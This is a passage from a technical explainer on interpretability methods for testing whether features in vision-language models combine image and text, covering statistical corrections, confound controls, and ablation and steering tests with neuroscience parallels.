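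The lack of noise also lets the researcher avoid the problem of probability summation by comparing VA with the larger of V and A for each pair. Averaging V, A and VA over all the pairs before comparing them would bring the problem back.

An autoencoder also has far more latents than a neural recording study would have neurons. Papadimitriou and colleagues used 4,096. If none of them integrates two modalities and a researcher tests each one at the 5 percent level, about 205 will pass by chance. If 100 do integrate and the test detects 80 of them, about 200 of the other 3,996 will also pass, so about 71 percent of the 280 reported latents will be false positives.

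*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) shows how convincing such results can look. Its title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it photographs of people in social situations. Because the researchers hadn't corrected for the number of tests, some voxels appeared to respond. The paper repeats the exercise with 300 film reviews and an untrained language model with random weights. Without a correction, some of the model's activation patterns correlated significantly with whether the review was positive.

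A simple correction, named after Bonferroni, divides the 5 percent level by the number of tests. For 4,096 latents, each would need a p-value below about 0.000012. This limits the chance of even one false positive to 5 percent, but it misses many weak effects. The Benjamini–Hochberg method instead limits the expected share of false positives among the latents reported. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one, at rank r, that satisfies

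p ≤ 0.05 × r / 4,096

All latents up to that rank pass. This makes the procedure more useful for a first search, when a researcher can tolerate a few mistakes in a long list.

*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) argues that none of the common ways of choosing latents controls the share of false positives among those chosen. These methods include reading the top examples, scoring automatic explanations and changing a latent to see what happens. The paper proposes using knockoffs, which are artificial copies of the latents that preserve their correlations with one another but have no relationship of their own to the outcome. If many copies score as well as the real latents, the scores are unreliable. The method is for finding latents related to a task, so a researcher would have to adapt it to test for integration.

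Correcting for multiple tests doesn't solve the earlier problems. The excess of 1 comes from the bias, not from chance, so it becomes more significant with more stimuli. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* similarly distinguishes errors of estimation from cases where the quantity measured isn't the one the claim is about.

### Repairs and their costs

Thresholds and competition act after the autoencoder computes the pre-activation, so the obvious repair is to read the latent at that point. There is some precedent: Gao and colleagues used pre-activations when they tested whether single latents could predict the labels in 61 classification datasets. But the pre-activation already includes the bias, so comparing VA with V + A still gives the wrong answer. The researcher needs the four-term comparison, which cancels the bias too. For the ReLU latent with contributions of 0.8, the two readings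 give:

| Reading | Image alone | Text alone | Both | Neither | Interaction I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Pre-activation | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.6 | −1 | 0 |

If the autoencoder scales each input to length 1, the researcher also has to undo the scaling by recording each vector's original length and multiplying w · x by it before adding the bias.

However, a pre-activation contains weak signals that the threshold may correctly remove. On Rajamanoharan and colleagues' account, a value of 0.8 could be interference from other features, in which case the feature was absent from both the image and the text. An interaction in the pre-activation could also lie entirely below the threshold, where it would never affect the latent's activation. It makes sense to report both readings and give more weight to an interaction that appears in both.

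Another fix is to bypass the encoder and measure the model's own activations x along the latent's decoder direction d, scaled to length 1, as d · x. This measurement is linear, so it can't create an interaction. If the four-term comparison isn't zero, the model produced the interaction.

However, d · x also picks up other features whose directions overlap with d. If d is (1, 0) and another feature has the direction (0.6, 0.8), activating only that feature at strength 1 gives a reading of 0.6. An interaction in the second feature would then appear in the reading for the first at 60 percent of its size. The encoder weights may partly correct for such overlaps, but the decoder direction doesn't.

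The modalities may also use different directions for the same concept, like the two baseball directions that Lee and colleagues found, which have a dot product of 0.58. If an image component and a text component each have strength 1, measuring along the image direction gives V = 1, A = 0.58 and VA = 1.58. The result is additive, but the enhancement index is 58 percent, whereas it would be 100 percent if the two directions were the same. Measuring along both directions helps, but the researcher first has to find the matching pair.

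A researcher who wants to keep the latent's actual activation can build an artificial vector that shows what addition would produce:

x_add = x(photo, neutral) + x(stand-in, question) − x(stand-in, neutral)

The autoencoder then encodes x_add and the real x(photo, question) in the same way, including any threshold, competition and scaling. If the model only adds the effects of the photo and the question, the two vectors are identical, and so are the latent's activations. In the train ticket example, the dog latent would be zero for both, so the comparison would correctly show no suppression. The main risk is that the autoencoder may encode x_add badly if it is unlike any activation vector the model normally produces.

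Replacing TopK with a fixed threshold after training removes only the competition between latents. Gao and colleagues found that this reconstructed activations as well as TopK when the average number of active latents was below the training level, but worse when it was above. Combined inputs are likely to need more latents, so the fix may work least well on the inputs where researchers most need it. Gao and colleagues largely removed the difference by training with two values of k at once, though this made reconstruction slightly worse at the original k.

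Measuring latents on the same stimuli used to choose them exaggerates their enhancement. If no latent integrates, and each measured enhancement index varies by chance with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the highest index among 4,096 independent latents will be about 36 percent. On new stimuli, that latent's expected index is zero.

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) guards against this by splitting 1,200 text sequences into 60 percent for training the autoencoder, 20 percent for selecting latents and 20 percent for testing them. It also compares the selected latents with others that activate about as often. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) follows a similar order for a model of particle-physics data and calls a latent a "candidate" until it has passed tests on new events.

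Splitting the data also reduces the multiple-testing problem. If the first part of the data yields a shortlist of 50 latents, the Bonferroni level for testing them on the second part is 0.001 instead of 0.000012. But splitting leaves fewer stimuli at each stage, which matters most for rare latents. In *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient*, the first search returned twelve latents that looked highly selective, but their top-activating tokens occurred only 3 to 29 times in the held-out text, too few for the planned test.

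On the held-out stimuli, the size of the effect matters more than its p-value. With 10,000 pairs, an average interaction of 0.02 is statistically significant even if the standard deviation across pairs is 1, but a latent with such an effect would be almost useless for detecting a particular combination. Reporting the average interaction in the latent's own units, with a confidence interval and the share of pairs that show it, makes clear how small the effect is.

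Researchers can also check sparse-autoencoder features against an untrained model, the baseline that Gupta and colleagues used for correlations. They have to train a second autoencoder on the untrained model's activations, and the thresholds may differ, so the shares of latents that pass in the two models won't be exactly comparable.

### Pairs from the same modality

An interaction that remains after these repairs may still have nothing to do with combining modalities, because adding any input gives the model more to process and can change how it distributes attention. Neuroscientists faced a similar question about whether two lights would affect a neuron in the same way as a light and a sound.

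Alvarado and colleagues tested this on 95 neurons in the superior colliculus of three cats. Of these, 48 responded to both light and sound, and 47 responded only to light. They presented two bars of light to every neuron, and a light with a burst of noise to the 48 multisensory ones. The stimuli had five levels of strength, from barely effective to strong enough to produce nearly the neuron's maximum response.

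| Neurons | Pair | Enhanced at one or more levels |
|---|---|---|
| Multisensory | Light and sound | 87% |
| Multisensory | Two lights | 17% |
| Visual only | Two lights | 19% |

Across all the tests with two lights, the response was significantly higher than the response to the better light alone in 5 percent of cases and significantly lower in 18.7 percent. Adding a second light to a light and a sound did not significantly change the average response, which was 16.5 impulses without the second light and 17.1 with it.

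The comparison is persuasive because each multisensory neuron serves as its own control. If a threshold in the neuron were enough to explain the enhancement, two weak lights should have produced it too. A ceiling on firing can't explain the difference either, since even two weak lights together tended to produce a smaller response than the sum of the responses to each light alone.

The comparison doesn't show that the neuron itself performs a special operation on inputs from different senses. Two lights may inhibit each other before their signals reach it. Multisensory and visual-only neurons responded to pairs of lights in almost the same way, and Alvarado and colleagues concluded that the difference comes from the neurons' inputs or the surrounding circuit. *A Neural Network Model of Multisensory Integration Also Accounts for Unisensory Integration* (Alvarado, Rowland and colleagues, 2008)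 reproduced both patterns with one model. The difference also develops with experience. According to *Cross-modal competition* (2019), inputs from different senses initially compete in these neurons, which later learn to combine them.

For a latent, the equivalent is to compare a photograph and a text with two photographs and with two texts. The ReLU latent that subtracts 1 shows how to read the results. If each photograph contributes 5 and each text contributes 1.5, the responses are:

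| Pair | Separate responses | Sum | Combined | Excess | Against the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two photographs | 4 and 4 | 8 | 9 | 1 | +12.5% |
| Photograph and text | 4 and 0.5 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 1 | +22% |
| Two texts | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 1 | +100% |

The excess is 1 for all three kinds of pair, so mixing modalities has no special effect. But a researcher who compared only percentages and left out the text pairs would find almost twice as much superadditivity for mixed pairs as for photograph pairs. The control therefore works best when the separate responses are equally strong in all three kinds of pair, or when the researcher compares the excesses instead of the percentages.

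Pairing two images or two texts is harder than flashing two lights. The model has to accept two images, which doubles the number of image tokens. Two texts also form one longer text, which may mean something different from its parts, as when "hot" followed by "dog" refers to a food.

If the excess is larger for mixed pairs than for matched pairs within each modality, the interaction probably depends on combining modalities. If it is the same size, the latent may still be useful. For example, in a latent's response, a question about opening a door without a key could interact just as strongly with a written description of a stranger's front door as with a photograph of one. Such a latent would show no effect specific to crossing modalities, but it could still combine information from the picture and the question, which is what a company monitoring for such requests needs.

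## Ruling out co-occurrence and leakage between modalities

A latent can respond to photographs and to text without combining them, even if a researcher has measured every response correctly. This can happen by three routes:

- Two concepts occur together in the data. If beach photographs usually come with captions about holidays, training may link the two, and a test set from the same source will show the link as a correlation.
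- One modality contains the other. A photograph of a shop window may include the word "sale", and a latent that only reads letters will respond to it.
- Attention copies content between modalities. In a fused model, the words after a photograph can take in what it shows, so a latent read at the word "this" may be active for a dog that the text never mentions.

Printed words are common in web images, and captions often repeat them. Lin, He and colleagues (*Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*, 2023) ran text-recognition software on LAION-2B, a set of about two billion captioned images. They found text in 54.6 percent of the images, and in a third of all images the caption repeated at least one printed word.

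Words visible in images can produce a high correlation between modalities without any recognition of objects. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 captions contain the word "sale", and that the word is visible in 70 of the images paired with those captions and in 30 other images. A latent that activates at strength 1 whenever the word appears in a caption or an image has a correlation of 0.67 between the two, the same as Lee and colleagues' two baseball latents.

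### CLIP neurons that read

In 2005, neuroscientists reported human neurons that responded to a particular person in photographs, in drawings and as a written name. The best known responded to the actress Halle Berry. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) describes similar neurons in CLIP. One responded to photographs of spiders and Spider-Man, drawings of Spider-Man, and the written word "spider". By contrast, a person detector in an older image classifier responded to faces but not significantly to drawings of faces or to text.

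Goh and colleagues studied only CLIP's image encoder, so all the inputs to the neurons were images. They use "text" to mean words that appear in images. They mention the match between images and captions as another possible kind of multimodality, but found it less interesting because CLIP's training directly optimizes for it. Their two "modalities" were therefore pictures of a thing and pictures of its name. The Spider-Man neuron is good evidence that CLIP matches these, which is impressive because the letters look nothing like a spider. It isn't evidence about captions, which go through a separate encoder.

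If a printed word counts as text wherever it appears, then a photograph with a word written on it is a combined input, and CLIP's image encoder could integrate the two parts. When Goh and colleagues wrote "iPod" eight times over a picture of a meerkat, the model gave "iPod" a probability of 95.5 percent and "meerkat" 0.2 percent. OpenAI's *multimodal neurons*, a summary of the work, describes how dollar signs activated a finance neuron and made the model classify a dog as a piggy bank. The classification mostly followed the writing in these examples, so they look more like one input overriding the other than like integration.

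Later studies found that reading and recognizing objects are partly separate in CLIP. Materzyńska and Torralba (2022), in *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP*, report that the image encoder can match a picture of a word to scenes the word describes. It is also good at matching nonsense words, which have no meaning, so it must process spelling separately from meaning to some extent. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, trained a separate sparse encoder for each attention head, one of several units that work in parallel in an attention layer. Most latents responded to objects in some heads and to printed words in others. The images that activated a given printed-word latent had little in common except similar lettering.

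A neuron that responds to both spiders and the word "spider" may receive two separate signals. Anyone who finds such a neuron in an image encoder needs to test each signal without the other.

### Sounds that make a mouse move

Neuroscientists have had a similar dispute over responses to sound in visual cortex. Driver and Noesselt noted in 2008 that the first such responses reported might have reflected arousal, wider pupils or tiny eye movements after a sudden noise.

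Bimbard, Sit and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Behavioral origin of sound-evoked activity in mouse visual cortex* by filming eight mice while recording from 640 neurons in their primary visual cortex. They played 12 videos and 12 sounds, including a grey screen and silence. They could identify the sound from the neurons' activity on 18 percent of presentations, compared with about 8 percent by chance. On its own, this result looks like good evidence that visual cortex processes sound.

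However, each sound also made the mice move in a characteristic way, mostly with small twitches of the whiskers. The researchers could identify the sound from the movements alone on 16 percent of presentations. A model that predicted the neural responses from movements and pupil size did as well as one that also included the sound. In three other mice, the researchers cut most of the fibres from auditory to visual cortex on one side of the brain, and the responses to sound were just as strong on that side.

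Bimbard and colleagues left open the possibility of a genuine auditory signal, and Oude Lohuis and colleagues found one (*Triple dissociation of visual, auditory and motor processing*, 2024). The signal came from auditory cortex and began about 27 milliseconds after the sound. Activity related to face and mouth movements began later, at about 80 to 100 milliseconds, and explained why neurons seemed to prefer certain sound frequencies. According to the University of Amsterdam (2024), the team separated the auditory signal from the movement-related activity by relating each neuron's activity to both the sounds and the movements.

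The two studies reach different conclusions about the role of auditory cortex. Bimbard and colleagues recorded mainly from the middle and deep layers and smoothed activity over tens of milliseconds, so they may have missed a small early signal. *Triple dissociation of visual, auditory and motor processing* reports that visual, auditory and movement-related activity occurred in largely separate groups of neurons. Therefore, even the genuine auditory signal is weak evidence that single neurons combine sight and sound.

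Printed words can be a confound for a latent, like the whisker twitches. A researcher can record which words appear in each image and test whether the words alone predict the latent's activation as well as the words and the pictured objects together.

### What each control should show

Several controls can distinguish the three routes from integration. The predictions below follow from how each route works and apply to a fused model that receives the image first.

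| Control | Concepts that occur together | Words in the image | Copying by attention | Integration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove written words from the images | No change | Response to images disappears | No change | No change |
| Mismatch the images and texts | Still responds to either concept | Follows the written word, not the object | Follows the image, whatever the text | Depends on the pairing |
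| Cross image concepts with text concepts | No interaction | No interaction | Usually no interaction | Interaction |
| Put the text first | Response over the image remains | Response over the image remains | Image no longer affects the text positions | Interaction disappears at the text, but may appear after both inputs |
| Block attention from text to image | Response over the image remains | Response over the image remains | Image no longer affects the text positions | Interaction disappears at the text |

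The simplest control is to use images without writing, but this may leave too few images. Lin and colleagues instead erased the words and filled the gaps from the surrounding pixels. Erasing part of an image can lower a model's response for reasons unrelated to the words, so they also erased areas in the positions where other images had text.

| Image | Average similarity to its caption |
|---|---|
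| Original, with text | 0.336 |
| Text erased | 0.297 |
| Randomly chosen text areas erased | 0.326 |

Erasing the text lowered the similarity by about 0.038, and erasing random areas lowered it by 0.010, so about three quarters of the drop came from losing the words. This may overstate CLIP's reliance on printed words in general, because LAION-2B excludes pairs that CLIP scored below 0.28 in similarity. Images that matched their captions only through printed words were therefore more likely to stay in the data. The same comparison works for a latent's activation.

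Shuffling the captions among the images breaks up the matching pairs but leaves each modality unchanged. Some shuffled pairs will still match by chance, which can be avoided by mismatching them deliberately. *Dyslexify* (2025) does this with printed words, writing the name of a different object at a random place on each image. Simple classifiers trained on the final layer of several CLIP models identified the written name more than 99 percent of the time. A latent that is active for dogs and for the word "dog" can be tested on a cat labelled "dog" and a dog labelled "cat".

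If a latent links beaches with holidays because the model was trained on matching pairs, it will still respond to a beach photograph paired with a caption about tax, so mismatched test pairs won't expose the link. The researcher needs examples that separate the two concepts within each modality, such as images of beaches in winter storms and texts about skiing holidays. If the latent is active for any beach in images but for any holiday in text, it represents two concepts.

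### Crossing images with texts

A full crossing pairs every image concept with every text concept. The smallest version has two of each. An example with two invented latents pairs a photograph of a door or a cat with the question "How do I open this without a key?" or "What colour is this?"

| Photograph | Latent A, key question | Latent A, colour question | Latent B, key question | Latent B, colour question |
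|---|---|---|---|---|
| Door | 7 | 4 | 8 | 3 |
| Cat | 5 | 2 | 4 | 3 |

A main effect is the average difference one input makes. For both latents, the average activation is 5.5 with the door and 3.5 with the cat, so the photograph has a main effect of 2. The average is 6 with the key question and 3 with the colour question, so the question has a main effect of 3.

The interaction is how much the effect of changing the photograph differs between the two questions. For latent A, changing the cat to a door adds 2 with either question, so the interaction is 0. For latent B, the same change adds 4 with the key question and nothing with the colour question, so the interaction is 4. A researcher who tested only the door with the key question and the cat with the colour question would find a difference of 5 for both latents and couldn't tell them apart.

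This is the four-term comparison from the previous section, with real photographs and questions instead of neutral ones. A threshold can create an interaction here too, so the researcher should also check the pre-activations.

Two concepts per modality are also too few to show what an interaction represents. For example, a latent might have an activation of 6 whenever the text names what is in the photograph, and 2 otherwise. Tested with only dogs and cats, it would have an interaction of 8 and could be mistaken for a latent about dogs. It does combine image and text, but it represents whether they match. Adding horses and boats would show this, because its activation would rise for every matching pair.

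With more concepts, the interaction for image i and text j is

Iᵢⱼ = Rᵢⱼ − (average for image i) − (average for text j) + (average over all pairs)

For latent B with the door and the key question, this is 8 − 5.5 − 6 + 4.5 = 1. The other three cells give 1 or −1, and the absolute values of all four add up to the interaction of 4.

Bimbard and colleagues applied the same formula to their mice, which were presented with all 144 combinations of 12 videos and 12 sounds, four times each. They counted the independent patterns of activity across the neurons that recurred reliably between presentations. On average, they found 79 patterns related to the videos, four related to the sounds and none related to the interaction. The visual cortex therefore behaved like latent A, with main effects of both inputs but no detectable interaction. With only four presentations of each combination, they could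 have missed an interaction confined to a few neurons.

Driver and Noesselt give another reason to vary how the stimuli relate, instead of only adding or removing one. They describe scalp recordings in which stimulating a second sense changed the brain's response within about 30 milliseconds, regardless of where the two stimuli were. An effect that depends only on the presence of a second stimulus could reflect general alerting. The boosted latent described earlier is similar, because any photograph raised it by the same amount.

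### Reversing the order and blocking attention

Copying can make a text feature respond to pictures. *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* studies a language model that learned only from text and was frozen while connected to an image encoder. The encoder had learned without captions, and only a single linear layer between the two was trained on images and text. That layer's output did not decode into words describing the image. Neurons deeper in the language model converted the visual content into related text. A latent after such neurons could be active for a photograph of a dog because the model has, in effect, already turned the photograph into the word "dog".

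In a left-to-right model, text before the image can't receive information from it. If a dog latent is active at the word "this" only because attention copied information about the dog there, putting the question before the image will make the latent's value at "this" the same for every photograph. But any interaction between image and text at that word would disappear too. Reversing the order shows where the image content came from, but not whether the latent combined it with the text.

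To test for integration in both orders, the researcher can add the same closing phrase after the two inputs and read the latent there. An interaction that appears in both orders is more convincing than one that appears in only one. An interaction may appear in only one order because the model rarely received the other in training.

Setting attention from text positions to image positions to zero blocks the connection between them without changing their order or anything else in the model. Blocking it only at the last word isn't enough, because earlier text positions may already hold information from the photograph and can pass it on.

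A position's attention weights add up to 1, so blocking attention to the image increases the weights on the text. If the image had 40 percent of the attention, the remaining weights grow by a factor of 1/0.6, or about 1.67. This increase alone could change a latent. Blocking an irrelevant passage of text that receives the same share of attention would show how large this effect is.

Attention can also produce an interaction when it only copies information. Suppose a door photograph would contribute 10 to a latent if it received all the attention, and a cat photograph would contribute 0. The question about a key directs 40 percent of the attention to the photograph, and the question about colour directs 20 percent. The latent's value is then 4 or 2 with the door and 0 with the cat under either question, so the interaction is (4 − 2) − (0 − 0) = 2. The question changes how much of the picture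 reaches the latent but adds no content of its own. To check for this, the researcher can hold the attention weights fixed while changing the question. If the interaction disappears, it came from the change in attention.

### Does the model's output need an interaction?

The same arithmetic can test a whole model. Hessel and Lee (2020), in *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?*, ask how well a trained model would do if its scores were only the sum of a score for the text and a score for the image. Their method, empirical multimodally-additive projection (EMAP), runs the model on every text with every image in a test set, including pairs that don't belong together. If f(t, v) is the model's score for text t and image v, the new score for pair i is

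f̂(tᵢ, vᵢ) = (average of f for text i over all images) + (average of f for image i over all texts) − (average of f over all pairs)

Hessel and Lee prove that this is the closest additive approximation, in squared error, to the model's scores on those texts and images. Computing it requires no retraining, but 500 pairs require 250,000 runs of the model.

They first checked the method on tasks designed to need both inputs, then applied it to seven tasks built from social media posts. The table shows some of the results as percentages of correct answers, except in the last row, which uses the F1 score, another measure of accuracy.

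| Task | Full model | Additive version | Same answer every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial task that requires an interaction | 99.0 | 53.8 | 50 |
| Questions about images (VQA 2.0) | 70.3 | 40.5 | 23.4 |
| Questions about images (GQA) | 60.3 | 41.0 | 18.1 |
| Sentiment of Twitter posts | 80.9 | 80.7 | 66.2 |
| How text and image relate in Twitter posts | 53.4 | 51.0 | 17.2 |

The task in the last row is the only one of the seven social media tasks where removing interactions made a noticeable difference. The sentiment task shows how comparing two models can overstate the role of interactions. A linear model, which can only add contributions from the text and the image, got 76.1 percent right, and a model capable of interactions got 80.9. The second model still got 80.7 percent with its interactions removed, so nearly all its advantage came from processing the text or the image better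 separately.

Hessel and Lee caution that the result applies to one model on one dataset and doesn't show what a task requires. If the image and the text each supply one yes-or-no fact, additive scores can also reproduce 14 of the 16 possible rules for combining the two facts into an answer, all except "exactly one is true" and "both or neither is true". With three facts from each modality, Hessel and Lee sampled more than five million rules and found none that additive scores fitted perfectly.

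The result also depends on the scale. EMAP uses the scores before the model turns them into probabilities. Suppose the score for "yes" is −4 with neither input, −2 with either one and 0 with both. These scores are exactly additive, but the logistic function converts them to probabilities of 0.02, 0.12 and 0.50, which have an interaction of 0.28.

EMAP applied to a model's outputs can't show whether a particular latent integrates the two modalities. A latent may have a strong interaction that makes no difference to the model's answers on a given test. If the additive version of the model does much worse, as on VQA 2.0, an interaction must arise somewhere in the model, but it may be spread over many latents. Applying the projection to the latent's own values tests that latent directly, and amounts to pairing every text with every image in the test set.

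### Shared neurons in two models

In *Do LLMs and VLMs Share Neurons for Inference?*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how many active neurons a text-only model and a vision–language model had in common. They gave the text-only model written maths problems and the vision–language model geometry problems with diagrams. They counted a neuron as active if removing it changed the model's internal output by at least a set amount on every problem. For two Qwen2.5 models, 6,312 neurons were active in at least one model, and 4,703 of these (74.5 percent) were active in both. They call the shared neurons a "modality-invariant inference subspace".

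The overlap has simpler explanations. The geometry prompts also contained the written problem and the model's own written answer, so both models were processing mathematical text. Most of the pairs were also built from the same language model, or backbone, and the overlapping neurons may have kept the function they had in it. The lowest overlap was 48.0 percent, for a pair the paper describes as having different backbones, although its list of models gives Llama 3 as the backbone of both.

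Cui and colleagues report no baseline for the overlap. Some neurons may be necessary for producing any sentence, and these would be in both sets whatever the task. That would also fit their finding that removing the shared neurons reduced every benchmark score to zero. A useful baseline would be the overlap when one model solves maths problems and the other describes photographs of food. To find out whether the diagrams matter, the researchers could give the vision–language model each written problem with its own diagram, with a different diagram and with none. If nearly the same neurons are active each time, the overlap is weak evidence that the shared neurons process images.

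Even a well-controlled overlap wouldn't identify integrating features. A neuron can be in both sets because it responds to numbers in text, even if it never responds to a diagram. The method would also exclude from the shared set any neuron that is active only when a diagram and a question occur together, because that neuron would never be active in the text-only model.

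## Testing a feature by removing or amplifying it

A latent's response can depend on both an image and a text without affecting the model's output. To test for an effect, researchers change the latent's value and compare the model's outputs with and without the change.

Ablation removes the latent. If its activation is z and its decoder direction is d, the researcher subtracts zd from the activation vector x and then runs the later layers. Steering amplifies the latent, either by adding a multiple of d to x or by clamping the latent to a chosen value. In *Large Multi-modal Models Can Interpret Features in Large Multi-modal Models*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues clamped a latent in LLaVA-NeXT that was active for photographs of canoes and kayaks. When prompted for a story about Alice and Bob based on an image, the model normally opened in a cozy living room. With the latent clamped to a high value,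 it wrote about paddling on calm water.

Correlation can't show that a model uses a latent, because the latent may be active for kayaks while the model relies entirely on another latent active at the same time. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), ablation suggests that a feature is necessary on the inputs tested, and steering suggests that it is sufficient in a given context. For example, Dhimoïla and colleagues' retrieval ablation suggested that most models can match captions without their unimodal latents.

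### Does removing the latent remove the interaction?

Clamping the kayak latent would change the story even if the latent responded only to images, so an effect on the output isn't by itself evidence of integration. A sharper test applies the four-term comparison to the model's output with and without the latent.

Suppose a score measures how strongly a model prefers giving a warning over answering directly. The image shows a stranger's front door, the text is the question about opening it without a key, and "neither" means a neutral image with neutral text. The table gives invented scores for the intact model, the model with latent P removed, and the model with latent Q removed.

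| Model | Neither | Image | Text | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 0 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Without P | 0 | 1.5 | 0.8 | 2.3 | 0 |
| Without Q | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 2 |

In the intact model, the interaction is 5 − 2 − 1 + 0 = 2. Removing either latent lowers the score for the pair, but only removing P eliminates the interaction. Without Q, the score falls by 1 for the image, 0.5 for the text and 1.5 for the pair, so Q only adds separate contributions from the image and the text. Without P, the score falls by 0.5, 0.2 and 2.7 respectively. A researcher who tested only single inputs would conclude that Q was more important than P.

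Even P might not combine anything itself. Suppose an image latent and a text latent each send 2 to a later neuron, which subtracts 3 from its total input and replaces negative results with zero. The neuron outputs 1 when both latents are active and 0 otherwise. Removing the image latent makes the output 0 for every input, so the interaction disappears even though that latent responds only to images. The test shows that the interaction depends on the latent, but the combining may happen in a later neuron.

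A more selective intervention keeps the latent and replaces its value for the pair with the value that addition would predict:

z_add = z(image, neutral) + z(neutral, text) − z(neutral, neutral)

This changes nothing for the image latent, since its predicted and actual values are the same. If a latent's activation is 6 for the pair and 0 otherwise, z_add is 0, so the intervention removes exactly the part that depends on the combination. If the interaction in the output then shrinks, the model was using the latent's own interaction. An autoencoder's threshold can create a spurious interaction in z, so it is safer to make the same replacement in the model's activations along d.

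Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks*, did something similar with whole activation vectors in text-only models. Their prompts said that the time between two months, such as January and March, was the same as the time between a third month, such as May, and a fourth that the model had to supply. They varied the three given months independently, split the last token's activations into additive and interaction terms, and subtracted one interaction term at a time.

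In Llama 3.1 8B, subtracting the interaction between the first two months sharply lowered accuracy around layers 15 to 17, as did subtracting the three-way interaction in later layers. The interactions between the other two pairs of months depended just as clearly on the difference between the months, but subtracting them hardly affected accuracy. A model can therefore contain a clear interaction that it doesn't use for the task.

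### Output scales and later layers

As with Hessel and Lee's method, the result depends on whether the researcher uses raw scores or probabilities. If the scores in the table are log-odds, the probabilities are:

| Model | Neither | Image | Text | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.99 | −0.12 |
| Without P | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.91 | −0.10 |
| Without Q | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.97 | 0.12 |

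Now removing P seems to leave the interaction almost unchanged, while removing Q seems to reverse it. This happens because a probability can't exceed 1, so the probability for the pair can be only slightly higher than for the image alone. *Interaction Testing in Variation Analysis* (2024) defines the absence of interaction separately for differences in probability, log-probability and log-odds.

Researchers should therefore choose the scale before seeing the results. Log-odds are a reasonable choice because contributions that go straight to the output add up on that scale, at least before the model's final normalization. If a crossed design shows that swapping a cat for a door raises the score with one question and lowers it with another, the interaction will appear on every scale that preserves the order of the scores.

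Later layers are harder to allow for. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, study how a component's effect depends on the rest of the model, using a formula of the same four-term form:

INT = Y(a) − Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a, M(a′)) + Y(a′)

Here Y is the output, a and a′ are two inputs, and M(a) is the component's value for input a. Y(a′, M(a)) is the output when the model processes a′ but the component keeps its value from a. INT is provably zero if the later layers only add and rescale over the range that the four runs cover. Otherwise, its size is at most the product of the change in the component, the change in the rest of the model, and a measure of how curved the later computation is.

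Swapping one real photograph for a similar one is less likely to make later layers create an interaction than swapping it for a grey rectangle. A researcher can also measure the interaction just after the latent's layer and at the output. If it appears only at the output, later layers produced it.

### Steering across modalities

Steering can show whether a concept learned mainly from one modality affects how the model processes the other. In *Through the LENS*, Kachko, Lapid and colleagues (2026) tested this in LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen3-VL. They used 8,192 "neighbourhoods" of similar activations at each layer instead of latents. They called a neighbourhood vision-dominated if at least 80 percent of its activations came from image patches, text-dominated if at least 80 percent came from words, and mixed otherwise.

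For each model and layer they chose 100 of these components, 50 vision-dominated and 50 text-dominated. They then moved the model's activations toward a component's centre μ:

x′ = (1 − α)x + αμ

They did this at image positions, text positions or both, for each of the two kinds of target, which gives six conditions. At layer 8 of LLaVA, moving image positions toward vision-dominated centres scored 1.307, and moving them toward text-dominated centres scored 1.244. Moving text positions toward vision-dominated centres scored 0.921.

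That last figure, 0.92, is a score out of 2, not a success rate. The model wrote eight continuations, and another AI model rated each from 0 to 2 for how well it expressed the concept and from 0 to 2 for fluency. Kachko and colleagues took the harmonic mean of the two average ratings, so averages of 0.75 and 1.25 would give 0.94. They kept each component's best score from 15 values of α, which somewhat inflates the result, and then took the median across components.

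The text-position condition had no image, only the prompt "I think that". The score is good causal evidence that image-derived activations can make a model write about the same concept, which supports matching, but it can't show that the model combines an image with a text. In LLaVA, steering was weaker and less reliable at layer 29, which had 472 mixed neighbourhoods, than at layer 8, which had none.

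### Neurons found in speech and tested on text

Nakai, Suresh and Demberg (2026), in *Generation-Step-Aware Framework for Cross-Modal Representation and Control*, compared overlap with intervention in two models that accept both speech and text in several languages. They listed the 1,000 neurons most selective for each of five languages, once from speech and once from text. The two lists for each language overlapped by 5 to 7 percent in SeamlessM4T and by 45 to 47 percent in Qwen2-Audio. Random neurons from the same layers overlapped by about 15 percent in both models, so the overlap in SeamlessM4T was below this baseline.

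The researchers intervened on a separate set of neurons that predicted which language the model would write when transcribing speech. They fixed these neurons at median values to push the output toward another language, then measured how much of it switched to that language's script. They repeated the intervention while the model copied written text.

| SeamlessM4T neurons found at | Switched when transcribing speech | Switched when copying text | Average ratio |
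|---|---|---|---|
| Generation step 6 | 68% | 27% | 0.36 |
| Generation step 11 | 81% | 40% | 0.49 |

Intervening on random or mid-ranked neurons switched less than 2 percent of the output, so the effect is specific to the chosen neurons. Transfer to text was much weaker in Qwen2-Audio, even though its overlap was larger. The overlap and the intervention involve different neurons, but the contrast shows that high overlap in one set doesn't guarantee shared control in another.

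The model received either speech or text, never both. A neuron near the output that selects German words would affect both tasks even if speech and text never interacted. These results therefore support shared control of the output, but they do not test integration.

### Correct when paired, wrong when split

In *Correct When Paired, Wrong When Split*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used joint inputs. They asked vision–language models about the same entity in three ways: with text alone that named it, with an image and text that used only a phrase like "the person in the image", and with an image and text that named it. For each version, they ranked neurons by their contribution to the answer.

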